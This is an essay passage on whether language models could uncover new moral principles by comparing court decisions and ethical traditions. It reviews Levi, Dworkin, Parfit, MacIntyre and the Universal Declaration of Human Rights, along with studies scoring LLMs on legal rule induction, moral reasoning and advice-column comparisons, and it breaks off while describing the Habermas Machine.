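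Levi's main example is the American law on dangerous products. In 1852 a New York court held that a supplier who had put the wrong label on a jar of poison was liable to a woman who had not bought it from him. Lawyers came to treat this as a rule about "inherently dangerous" things. Later courts applied the rule to a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. A sound scaffold isn't especially dangerous, so the category now included the many things that are dangerous only when badly made. In 1916 New York's highest court applied the rule to a car with a defective wheel, and the old category now served little purpose.

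A linking term that changed its meaning halfway through Swanson's kind of chain would be a mistake, but Levi treats such changes as part of how the law grows. A program that held "inherently dangerous" to its 1852 meaning would never have connected the poison to the car, while one that let meanings change freely could connect almost anything. Levi explains how judges moved from one case to the next but gives no test of whether they were right to do so.

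### Dworkin's tests of fit and justification

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered such a test in *Law's Empire* (1986). A judge with a hard case should first ask which principles fit enough of the past decisions. If several do, she should choose the one that best justifies the whole record morally. Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, who knows all the law and has unlimited time to work out the principles behind it. Hercules may dismiss some past decisions as mistakes, but if he dismisses too many, his principle no longer fits.

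In an earlier essay, "Hard Cases" (1975), Dworkin used Warren and Brandeis's argument for a right to privacy as an example. He noted that some people regarded the argument as a brilliant fraud, because the judges Warren and Brandeis cited had not mentioned such a right. He replied that the argument might fail but its aim was sound, since decisions can show that a right exists even if the judges who made them never named it.

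His two tests help show where New York and Georgia disagree. Parker's combination of property and trust fits the English judges' reasons better than privacy does. Privacy is stronger on justification, because it explains what is wrong with publishing a man's diary when the diary is worth nothing. Someone who cares mainly about fit will tend to agree with Parker, and someone who gives more weight to justification will tend to agree with Georgia.

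A language model that has learned from a large share of the world's published case law resembles Hercules in the breadth of its legal knowledge. It could help considerably in testing whether a principle fits past decisions, because no lawyer can read every decision that might contradict it. But the second test requires moral judgment, which knowing more cases does not supply.

### Agreement about cases without agreement about principles

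The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought that much moral reasoning could rely on judgments about cases, without a theory. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they defended the old practice of starting from cases with obvious answers and moving by small steps to harder ones.

Jonsen and Toulmin drew their main modern evidence from a commission that the US Congress set up in 1974 to recommend rules for research on human subjects. Jonsen was one of its eleven members, and Toulmin worked for it. They reported that the members, who had different professions and religious views, usually agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable but appealed to different principles when they explained why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be more certain about a case than about any principle that would explain it.

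If this is right, verdicts on cases may be better material to combine than moral theories. But one commission is limited evidence, and Jonsen and Toulmin were describing their own experience. The members also had to produce joint recommendations, which gave them a reason to compromise. They were all Americans of the same period, so they could have shared blind spots. And they did agree on some principles, since their Belmont Report set out three (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), though people with very different theories could accept principles this general.

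### Which similarities matter

Legal theorists such as Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin deny that analogy can do this by itself. Any two cases are alike in countless ways. Donoghue's ginger beer and the exploding gun were both goods that one person bought and another used, and both were small enough to carry. To know that the first similarity matters and the second doesn't, a judge needs a principle about what sellers and makers owe to people who use their goods. Once she has that principle, she can apply it directly to the new case without relying on the old one.

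One reply is that people can often recognise a relevant similarity before they can say what makes it relevant, much as they can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. They can then find the principle by changing the facts of the case and checking whether their verdict changes. For example, the ginger beer could have come in clear glass, so that Donoghue could have seen the snail. If that would change our verdict, then part of the reason for holding the maker liable was that she had no chance to inspect the drink. If our verdict would be the same had she paid for the drink herself, then it didn't matter who bought it.

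Alexander and Sherwin can answer that our verdicts must have followed an unstated principle all along. This hardly matters for discovery, because nobody knew the principle until we compared the cases. The more serious worry is that verdicts can also follow an unstated prejudice, and varying the case will then reveal that prejudice instead.

Tests for language models can avoid the problem by building an answer into the task. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) asks models to find the significant distinctions between a case and a precedent. It defines a distinction as significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. But the models receive a hierarchy of legal factors along with the two cases, so they do not have to work out how the factors bear on the dispute.

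### From legal principles to moral ones

A court must normally follow the decisions of higher courts even when it thinks them unjust. This is reasonable because people need to know how the law applies to them and similar cases deserve similar treatment. But nobody has to accept a moral judgment merely because someone has already made it. A philosopher who uses reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, may give up any of those judgments.

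The principle that best explains a set of court decisions can be monstrous, as decisions about American slavery show. In State v. Mann (1829), North Carolina's highest court held that a man had committed no crime when he shot and wounded Lydia, an enslaved woman he had hired, as she ran from him. Judge Thomas Ruffin admitted that everyone must reject the rule as a matter of moral right, but he thought slavery required it. Dworkin's second test, which picks the morally best of the principles that fit the decisions, would not help much here, because any principle that fitted them well would be a bad one.

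The law also leaves out much of morality on purpose. Parker quoted another judge's remark that many moral obligations are too delicate for courts to enforce by awarding money. Warren and Brandeis thought gossip degraded a whole society, but they would have allowed most spoken gossip, since each instance usually does little harm and a ban would restrict free speech. The lack of a legal remedy is therefore weak evidence that an act is morally acceptable.

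It is also unclear whether these examples are discoveries. Parker thought that recognising a right to privacy would mean making new law, which courts had no authority to do. Warren and Brandeis had already answered this objection in a footnote, saying that they were only applying an existing principle to new facts and that judges had often made law anyway. If Georgia's judges created the right in 1905, the English cases did not already imply it, and it was not undiscovered public knowledge. Whether the judges created or discovered the right makes little practical difference in law, because it binds people in Georgia either way. In ethics, nobody has the authority to make an act wrong by announcing that it is, so a principle that past cases only suggest still needs its own argument.

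Case law nevertheless has an advantage over most moral writing. Paseri and Durante (2025) point out in *Examining epistemological challenges of large language models in law* that an opponent and a third party scrutinize every legal claim, as do legal scholars over time. The opponent has a strong incentive to find the difference that undermines an analogy. Court reports therefore contain many objections and awkward facts that a single author might have missed, which are useful even to a reader who rejects the verdict.

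### Tests of language models on court decisions

In *Legal Rule Induction*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task close to what Warren and Brandeis did. They gave the models sets of five to ten Chinese judgments, with the cited statutes removed so that the models could not copy the answers, and asked for the rules the cases shared. Each rule had to apply to more than half of the cases in its set. Legal researchers prepared the correct rules for 216 sets. Some rules were explicit, contained in a statute, and others were implicit patterns in how the courts decided.

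| Model and method | Explicit rules found | Implicit rules found | Proposed rules that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering directly | 75% | 43% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 42% | 14% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3, checking its rules and adding more | 85% | 65% | 57% |
| Ministral-8B, a small model trained on the task | 83% | 58% | 72% |

The implicit rules matter more here because no statute states them. All four models found fewer implicit rules than explicit ones, but this gap may exaggerate how hard unwritten rules are to find. Each explicit rule applied to every case in its set, which made it easier to spot, and the models may have known the statutes from training. DeepSeek-V3 found the most implicit rules, but more than two in five of the rules it proposed were wrong. It also graded the answers, including its own, so its score may be unreliable.

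Before training, Ministral-8B found only 21 per cent of the implicit rules. Its improvement with training suggests that finding shared rules is partly a skill that models can learn, as is predicting what two scientific papers lead to. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

However, the test omits the hardest part of Warren and Brandeis's work, which was noticing that cases about letters, etchings and recipes for animal medicine were related. Fan and colleagues had already grouped the judgments by the statutes they cited, so the models did not have to work out which cases belonged together.

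*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) tests a more basic skill, recognising a case's holding, which is the legal rule the court established or applied. On 5,314 examples, GPT-4o scored 0.742 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Five models that other researchers had built for legal text scored between 0.717 and 0.770. A model needs this skill to use case law at all, but such tests reward the accepted reading of a decision. In 1889 the accepted reading of Prince Albert v. Strange was that it protected property and trust, so "privacy" would have counted as a wrong answer.

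Even a correct implicit rule may not be a principle that anyone should adopt. Fan and colleagues' example is that Chinese courts often sentence men more harshly than women for comparable crimes, although no statute requires it. A model that reported this would have found a real pattern by comparing many judgments. Someone would still need a view about what justice requires to decide whether the pattern reflects a good reason for leniency or a bias that courts should correct.

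## Combining ethical traditions

If Swanson's model works anywhere in ethics, it should work across moral traditions. These traditions developed in different languages and institutions, and a writer in one can spend a whole career without reading the main texts of another. Opposing lawyers in one country, by contrast, search the same body of decisions, and each has a reason to read what helps the other side.

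### How far philosophers read across languages

Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy*, measured this separation by counting citations in 93 articles from recent issues of twelve prestigious English-language journals. They recorded the original language of every work cited, so a translation of Aristotle counted as Greek. Only 90 of the 3,556 citations were to works not originally in English. Of the 2,166 citations to work from 2000 or later, only one was to such a work. All 90 were to works originally in ancient Greek, Latin, German, French or Italian, so no article cited anything first written in Chinese, Sanskrit or Arabic, even in translation.

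Journals in other languages looked very different.

| Journals | Citations | Originally in the article's own language | Originally in English | Originally in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite English-language | 3,556 | 97% | (same) | 3% |
| Various European languages | 2,883 | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Elite Spanish-language | 8,421 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| Elite Chinese-language, general | 2,047 | 32% | 44% | 24% |
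| Elite Chinese-language, on the history of Chinese philosophy | 882 | 98% | 1% | 2% |

The Chinese rows complicate the comparison with Swanson, because the Chinese and English-language literatures are already in contact. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that 92 per cent of articles in the general Chinese journals cited at least one foreign-language source. Some connections that seem undiscovered to people who read only English may therefore already be published in Chinese. A language model that reads both languages could find them by searching, as GPT-5 found old solutions to Erdős problems, but they would not be new ideas. A better place to look for new connections is between English-language ethics and the specialist study of Chinese thought, because neither field cites much work outside its own language.

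The figures probably overstate the separation a little. The English-language sample has no journals specialising in Asian or comparative philosophy, and a modern book in English about Confucius counts as English. The figures also measure only language. The Crooked Timber post *my experience with geopolitics of knowledge in political philosophy so far* (2024) argues that language is not the main obstacle, because political philosophers in Europe and the English-speaking world treat colleagues from the Global South as "providers of particular cases and data" for other people's theories. If so, translating more books would not be enough.

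Newer data show little sign of change. In the 2018 study, Jürgen Habermas was the only one of the hundred recent authors most cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who had spent most of his career outside the English-speaking world, writing mainly in another language. *The 378 Most-Cited Contemporary Authors in the SEP* (Schwitzgebel 2024) repeated the count and found Habermas tied for 103rd place and Michel Foucault for 187th. The new count also included co-authors and editors, so Habermas's small drop means little. Philosophy is not unusual in this respect. *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière 2025) examined almost 1.5 billion references from all academic fields and found that 98.89 per cent were to documents in English, although its data mislabel some works in other languages as English.

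### Agreement on rights without agreement on reasons

Comparing ethical traditions can produce an overlap, a combination or a correction. An overlap is a claim that people in each tradition already accept. A combination joins parts of several traditions into a claim that nobody in any of them had made. A correction uses one tradition to fix a fault in another. Only combinations and corrections could be undiscovered public knowledge, but overlaps are by far the easiest to find and can be mistaken for it.

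*The Polymathics of AI Ethics* (Venegas Obando, 2025) takes a small example from a textbook by Bryan Van Norden. Kant, Mengzi (a Confucian philosopher) and the Daodejing (a founding text of Daoism) all favour returning a lost wallet. For Kant, the act has moral worth only if the finder does it out of respect for the moral law. Mengzi wants the finder to feel compassion for the owner and disdain for theft. In the Daodejing, the truly virtuous person returns the wallet because keeping it never occurs to him. If the finder badly wants the money but returns the wallet anyway, a Kantian can admire him, while a Daoist will think he has fallen short. Agreement between traditions about one case is therefore weak evidence that they will agree about the next.

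The most famous overlap between ethical traditions is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. In V. Bradley Lewis's account, someone asked the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain how people with such different beliefs had agreed, and he replied that they could agree on the rights "provided no one asks us why". In Maritain's own version, other people said this at a meeting of a national commission of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. The drafting fits the remark fairly well. Delegates removed the words "by nature" from the first article and did not adopt a Brazilian proposal to say that human beings are made in the image of God, since either phrase would have committed everyone to a particular justification for the rights.

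This may not have been an agreement between separate traditions. In 1947 and 1948, according to The UNESCO Courier (2019), UNESCO asked intellectuals, politicians, theologians and activists around the world about the philosophical basis of human rights, and writers have often cited the replies as evidence that the rights are universal. But the anthropologist Mark Goodale, who collected the replies in a book, writes in his *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary* that by 2005 almost every reference to the survey could be traced to a single book from 2001. One committee member, Richard McKeon, wrote the official report to the UN, and the annotated table of contents in Goodale's book describes the report's approach as largely McKeon's own. A similar problem is likely when a language model summarises what the world's traditions have in common, because the summary may mostly reflect the model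 rather than the traditions.

Maritain's influence on the text is also doubtful. *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018) calls his role in the drafting marginal. According to Angelus News' *how a catholic thinker made human rights universal*, John Humphrey, who compiled the first drafts, recalled that "Catholics and communists, with the latter a poor second" had dominated the debates. Two of the most influential delegates, Peng-chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon, had doctorates from Columbia and Harvard. To the extent that the delegates shared a background, their agreement is weaker evidence about Confucian or Islamic ethics.

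Overlap between ethical traditions is useful. People who disagree about God can use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to criticise torture, and AI-written statements for divided groups aim at the same kind of agreement. But the Declaration doesn't include the reasons for its principles, and without them nobody can work out what it implies for a case the drafters never considered.

### Parfit's Triple Theory

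In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit tried to combine three theories that philosophers usually treat as rivals. Rule consequentialists think everyone should follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. Kantians, on Parfit's reading, think everyone should follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for all to accept. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit's combined view, the Triple Theory, is that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks principles that pass all three tests.

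The most surprising part is the argument from the Kantian theory to the consequentialist one, which in simplified form goes like this:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for all to accept.
2. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose the principles that would make things go best.
3. Nobody has opposing reasons, such as self-interest, strong enough to make that choice irrational.
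4. There are no significantly different principles that everyone could rationally choose.
5. Therefore everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

Premise 1 comes from the Kantian tradition, and the conclusion is rule consequentialism. Parfit said that the three schools had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. The claim was new, even though philosophers in these schools had been reading and criticizing each other for generations. Their literatures were complementary but not isolated, as in some of Swanson's later cases.

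Susan Wolf replied in "Hiking the Range", a comment printed in the same work. She thinks each school has seen something important that the others tend to miss, and that forcing them together loses some of it. Kantians, for example, care about not using people merely as tools. Suppose a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander in front of it. A principle that allows the push would save more lives, but Wolf argues that people could rationally prefer one that forbids it, accepting a greater risk of death in return for more control over their own lives. If everyone could rationally choose that principle, premise 4 is false.

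A defender of Parfit can say that using someone in this way is bad in itself, and that once we count this badness, forbidding the push may make things go best after all. This saves the argument but changes the meaning of "best", so a traditional consequentialist who accepts the conclusion may have agreed to something closer to Kant than he expected. Wolf also thinks it would be no disaster if morality had no single highest principle. Anyone who agrees will see a successful combination of theories as only one possible outcome, and will want to know what it leaves out.

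### How Aquinas corrected Aristotle

Alasdair MacIntyre gives the best-known account of a correction in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). Theologians in thirteenth-century Paris followed Augustine, but Latin translations had recently given them access to nearly all of Aristotle's work, and the two disagreed about why people do wrong. Aristotle blamed ignorance, bad upbringing, or desires that overpower reason. Augustine recalled that as a boy he had stolen pears he didn't want, simply because stealing them was forbidden. He concluded that a person's will can turn away from a good that he sees clearly.

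On MacIntyre's account, Thomas Aquinas saw that the Aristotelian and Augustinian traditions each lacked something the other could supply. Augustine's idea of the will could explain failures that Aristotle's psychology could not. Aristotle's work on the virtues and practical reasoning gave Augustine's followers a detailed account of ordinary moral life. Aquinas also argued that Aristotle's account of happiness was incomplete by Aristotle's own standard. Aristotle had said that complete happiness lacks nothing, but every earthly life lacks something and can end in misfortune. Aquinas concluded that complete happiness must lie beyond this life.

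MacIntyre argues from such cases that people have good reason to accept a correction from another tradition if it solves a problem they already recognised by their own standards and explains why they had been unable to solve it. This test is more useful than asking whether a new view sounds wise, because followers of the older view can check both points themselves.

But the test doesn't always give one answer. An Aristotelian who doesn't believe in an afterlife can accept that every earthly life lacks something and conclude that Aristotle set the standard for happiness too high. Aquinas also didn't persuade all the experts of his time. In 1277, three years after his death, the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions, some of which Aquinas had probably held. MacIntyre had become a Catholic and a follower of Aquinas by the time he wrote the book, so his view that the correction succeeded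 is unsurprising.

### When a linking word changes its meaning

The shift in meaning that troubled Harsanyi's use of "utility" is also the main danger in joining traditions. The following argument takes one premise from Kant and one from an imaginary guide for nurses:

1. Nobody may give up dignity in exchange for something else.
2. A patient who lets a nurse wash her gives up some dignity in exchange for better health.
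3. Therefore no patient may let a nurse wash her.

The conclusion follows only if "dignity" means the same thing in both premises, and it doesn't. Kant meant the worth that every person has as a rational being, which is above any price and which nobody loses by being in hospital. In the guide, the word means privacy and composure. With these meanings substituted for the word, the first premise forbids trading away one's worth as a person and the second describes a loss of privacy, so nothing follows from the two together.

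The mistake is easy to notice here because the conclusion is absurd, but it is harder to notice when many people already hold the conclusion. Someone might argue that the state must protect everyone's dignity, that severe dependence on others takes dignity away, and that the state must therefore allow severely dependent people to have help in dying. There are serious arguments for such laws, but this one fails because dependence cannot take away the dignity that states must protect under human rights documents.

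Even the people UNESCO consulted had not settled what "dignity" meant. In UNESCO's *Human Rights*, which Maritain introduced, Arnold Lien describes human rights as the keystone of human dignity, and says that in essence they amount to complete freedom to develop one's capacities. The two human rights covenants that the UN adopted in 1966 instead derive the rights from dignity. A program that recorded only that "dignity" and "rights" are connected would treat the two claims as the same.

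Translation can cause the same kind of shift. During the drafting of the Declaration, Chang proposed supplementing "reason" with a Confucian idea that he translated literally as "two-man-mindedness", meaning roughly an awareness of other people. The committee used the word "conscience", which lost most of that idea. An English reader will probably take "conscience" to mean a private sense of right and wrong, which is less social than what Chang proposed.

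Sometimes a shift in a word's meaning points to a missing premise worth finding. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. Jain monks teach that pulling up an onion harms many tiny living beings. Together, these claims don't show that Mill's principle would let the law restrict onion farming, because by "others" Mill mainly meant other people. To reach that conclusion, we have to add the premise that the law may protect tiny living beings as "others" too. Neither Mill nor the monks said this, and most readers will reject it. But the same argument about crabs needs a similar premise, which Parliament now partly accepts.

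A language model could help check this by collecting every passage in which an author explains or uses a term, writing out the meaning, and testing whether the argument still holds when that meaning replaces the word. This will work better for texts that define their terms, as Kant's do, than for the Daodejing, whose opening lines say that the names we give things are not constant.

### Whether traditions share any standards

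In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argued that modern moral debates never end because each side starts from premises inherited from a different tradition, and no common standard exists for weighing them. One person appeals to rights, another to the general welfare, and a third to what people deserve. He later argued that each tradition also has its own standards for what counts as a good argument, and that no neutral standpoint exists from which to compare them.

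MacIntyre applied this to Aristotle and Confucius in a 1991 essay. Aristotle's virtues are those of a citizen in a Greek city-state, and Confucian writers had no word for such a state. Confucian virtue depends on *li*, the rites and manners that govern how people treat each other, which Aristotle has no word for. A reader who equates the two because both are labelled "virtue" may miss most of what each thinker was talking about. If MacIntyre is right, a person who combines claims from the two traditions will judge the result by the standards of one of them, usually without realising it.

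*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* illustrates the danger. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) built a system that sorts moral cases among fifteen theories, with Confucian ethics and Aquinas's ethics both listed as kinds of virtue ethics. Most of their 450 cases came from personal stories in online forums, and a language model wrote some where they could not find enough. The system reached 88.89 per cent accuracy, measured against labels that people had given the cases. This result can't show whether Confucius belongs with Aristotle, because the list of theories already assumed that he does.

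MacIntyre also offered a partial answer to his own doubts. A person can learn a second tradition as a child learns a language, from the inside and without translating each sentence into the first. He called this acquiring a "second first language". Someone who has done it can tell what cannot be said in one of the traditions, and can recognise when one has the answer to a problem that has troubled followers of the other. Aquinas is his main example. Such a person can compare the traditions without a neutral standpoint, but very few people will be qualified to do so.

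In 1974 the philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to think that doubts about understanding other traditions are exaggerated. We can identify a foreign belief as a belief about justice only if we already agree with its holders about a great deal, including much of what they call just. On this view, total failure to understand another tradition is impossible, and partial failures are ordinary problems that patience can solve. Davidson seems right about total failure. But two writers can agree about most examples of justice and still mean slightly different things by the word, and that difference is enough to make an inference that combines their claims fail.

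A language model is in some respects an obvious candidate for MacIntyre's bilingual reader, because it has learned from Chinese and Greek texts in their original languages. But MacIntyre thought that learning a tradition also means taking part in its way of life, and a model has learned only from the tradition's writing.

### The ethical resonance hypothesis

*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (Zgliczyński-Cuber, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal for using AI in this area. It suggests that suitably designed AI systems, called ethical resonators, could find "moral meta-patterns" that humans cannot see. One part of the system would propose patterns from a large body of ethical material, and another would check them for consistency and send back criticisms. No such system exists, so the paper offers a definition and a research plan but no results.

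By his definition, a meta-pattern must appear in different ethical systems across cultures, be logically consistent, produce coherent judgments about new cases, and remain stable over time. He proposes measuring the first property by the proportion of ethical systems that contain the pattern.

A moral mistake can have all four properties. For most of recorded history, writers in nearly every major tradition held that husbands should have authority over their wives. The rule is logically consistent, anyone can apply it to a new household, and it lasted for thousands of years. A resonator that worked as planned would report it as a meta-pattern. The measure of universality also favours principles that traditions already share. No ethical system contained Parfit's Triple Theory before he published it or Aquinas's corrections before he made them, so both would have scored close to zero. Zgliczyński-Cuber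 could reply that a pattern may be implicit in a tradition even if nobody in it has stated it, as Warren and Brandeis said of privacy. Counting implicit patterns would let new principles score well, but the rule about husbands would score just as well.

He also suggests checking whether independent AI systems arrive at the same patterns. Agreement would be good evidence if the systems were independent, but most large models learned from much of the same text and tend to share its mistakes. Another proposed check is whether a pattern predicts how ethical systems will change. This has the same fault as time-slicing, because people's moral views can change for the worse. A more promising idea is to have experts judge the patterns without knowing whether a person or a machine proposed them. This would at least remove prejudice for or against AI, though the experts would still need reasons for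 their verdicts.

Zgliczyński-Cuber acknowledges that incompatible patterns may fit the same moral data equally well, that a system may find meaningless correlations, and that the training data are themselves products of human culture. He says that a meta-pattern gets its authority from harmonising human interests in a way that maximises well-being and minimises suffering. Many utilitarians would accept that, but a Kantian or a Daoist would not. The proposal therefore judges between traditions by a standard taken from one of them, as MacIntyre would have predicted.

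### What the training text leaves out

Any method that relies on language models depends on which traditions they have learned from. OpenAI reported in 2020 that about 93 per cent of the words in the training text of GPT-3, an early large model, were English. Meta reported that the training text of Llama 2, released in 2023, was just under 90 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. Developers have since added more text in other languages, but many no longer publish such figures, so it is hard to say how large the imbalance is now.

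A tradition's share of the words in a model's training data is only a rough guide to how well its ideas are represented there. The Analects of Confucius is short and has many English translations, several of which any large model will have learned from. But the centuries of Chinese commentary on it, in which scholars argued over hard cases and unclear terms, are mostly untranslated. A model could therefore learn a tradition's famous sayings well but its working arguments badly. This would make it harder to combine the tradition with another, because a careful reader would learn what the terms linking the two mean from the commentaries.

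Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behavior was in 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than the Americans did. They were more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience to authority and violations of sanctity, such as sexual acts that most people find disgusting. For almost all the companies, the larger and more capable models' ratings differed more from the Americans' ratings.

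Kirgis could not tell whether these differences come from the training text or from later training, in which companies shape a model's answers. His human sample was also entirely American, so the study does not measure how much the models differ from people in other countries. But it suggests how a skewed model might go wrong when it compares traditions. In one of his examples, a girl takes the family car after her father has told her to be home. A Confucian would see serious disrespect for a parent, while a model that gives little weight to authority may rate it a minor offence. If such a model were asked to reconcile Confucian and liberal ethics, it would probably use the liberal view to correct the Confucian one much more often than the reverse, even when the Confucian argument was better.

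## What language models have contributed to moral argument so far

Researchers have compared language models with an advice columnist, scored their moral reasoning and used them to draft statements for divided groups. Such studies can test four things: whether a claim was absent from earlier writing (novelty), whether the reasons for it are good (quality), whether a model's answers match people's views or win their approval (agreement), and whether the answers change what people believe or do (persuasion).

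A moral insight needs novelty and quality, but it may get little agreement at first. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote a well-argued essay against punishing homosexuality but never published it. Most of his English contemporaries would have rejected it.

### What the existing tests measure

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and counted how many used each kind of measure. A paper can appear in more than one row.

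| What the papers measured | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Whether verdicts match a reference answer | 52 |
| Whether verdicts stay consistent across similar or repeated questions | 28 |
| The quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Whether verdicts fall within a reasonable range | 10 |
| How the model's answers compare with human ones in a blind test | 7 |

None of these measures novelty. The test cases also leave little room for it, because in nearly all the papers the experimenters had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1 per cent.

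The survey also found no paper that checked whether a model's stated reasons actually led to its verdict. This matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust a model to act by itself, but less for discovery, because a good argument is worth having however the model arrived at it.

### Comparisons with a newspaper ethicist

The best-known comparison uses The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral dilemmas. Danica Dillion and three colleagues posted the comparison online in 2024 and published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly higher than explanations by other participants.

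In the second, 900 people rated advice by Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from the column, without being told that an AI had written any of it. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

This study tested quality as ordinary readers perceive it. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did, which could explain part of its advantage. All the raters were American, and some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training text. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah has thought about for a long time. His objection is even stronger for novel answers, since unfamiliar moral claims usually take longer to appreciate than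 familiar ones, so quick ratings probably favour conventional advice.

An earlier study had a similar result and a similar weakness. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were wrong or acceptable. They rated GPT-4's explanations higher than university students' on most measures. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style.

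In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) addressed three of these problems. They used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's release and recruited academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and members of the public. To reduce differences in style, they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the model had in effect "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". This makes the comparison of quality fairer, but a model imitating a columnist is unlikely to produce ideas that the columnist lacks.

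The raters, who did not know the source, found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only eleven of them made such choices, and the margin of error runs from about a third to three-quarters. The study therefore does not establish that experts consider GPT-4 as good as Appiah.

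Meincke and colleagues then asked 642 other people which advice they preferred. One group had to say whose advice they wanted before reading any, and they chose the AI for 27.4 per cent of dilemmas. A second group read both answers with the sources labelled and found the AI's more useful 46.8 per cent of the time. A third group read them without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7 per cent of the time. The first two figures may differ partly because the groups answered different questions. The last two are easier to compare because the question was the same, and they suggest that some people discount advice just because an AI wrote it.

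Readers liked GPT-4's advice on four dilemmas less than people had expected to like it. In these cases, Appiah had given clear instructions, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that AI advice changed people's moral decisions about as much as human advice did. The results also suggest that people use advice as a shortcut. If so, the persuasiveness of a model's advice is very weak evidence that it contains an insight.

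### Scoring moral reasoning

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, tried to score moral reasoning itself. They built a benchmark called AMAeval for "artificial moral assistants", meaning systems that help people think through a moral decision without making it for them. The benchmark divides moral reasoning into two steps:

1. Derive a precept for the case from an abstract value. In one example, a doctor called Lucas learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The value of sanctity yields the precept that he should uphold the sanctity of life.
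2. Decide whether the consequences of an action satisfy or break that precept. Helping the patient die would break it.

Two OpenAI models wrote the cases and sample reasoning, and human judges with at least graduate-level education graded the reasoning. The models under test graded the same reasoning and produced their own, which a separate classifier graded. The overall score weights the two parts equally, with a deduction for how far the model's grades for the first step were from the judges'.

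Of the 18 open models that Galatolo and colleagues tested, Qwen 2.5-32B did best, with a score of 62.19. No model matched the human grades for the first step more than 42 per cent of the time, but one matched them 71 per cent of the time for the second. Part of this gap comes from the grading, which allowed five grades for the first step and only two for the second.

The scores for the models' own reasoning are limited evidence of their ability. Gemma 3-12B scored 98 per cent on the second step, but the classifier that scored it had agreed with the human judges on only 75 per cent of test examples. Galatolo and colleagues also left out closed models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest systems, even those of 2025.

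A new moral claim could appear at the first step, since in an unfamiliar situation a familiar value may require something that nobody has yet put into words. But AMAeval grades only how convincing the derivation is, so an original precept and a commonplace one can get the same score.

In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested whether models notice when important values conflict. In April 2025 they gave four models three kinds of choice, running each model 15 times. A "taboo" trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A "tragic" trade-off is between two sacred values, such as safety and protecting the environment. A "routine" trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute.

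People in earlier research found tragic choices the hardest. The models rated taboo choices as easy, as people do, but on average they rated tragic choices no harder than routine ones (4.69 against 4.93). The models differed widely, with GPT-4o's ratings following the human pattern in 87 per cent of runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in only 7 per cent.

This test measures agreement with people, and a model's difficulty ratings may have little to do with how well it reasons. The result is still a reason for caution, because moral philosophers often arrive at new distinctions by asking what is lost when two important values conflict. A system that treated such conflicts like a choice between jobs might not raise that question.

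### The Habermas Machine

Two systems from 2024 used language models to combine the moral and political views of many people. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the first in the journal *Science*. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in free and open discussion. It works as follows:

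1. The members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
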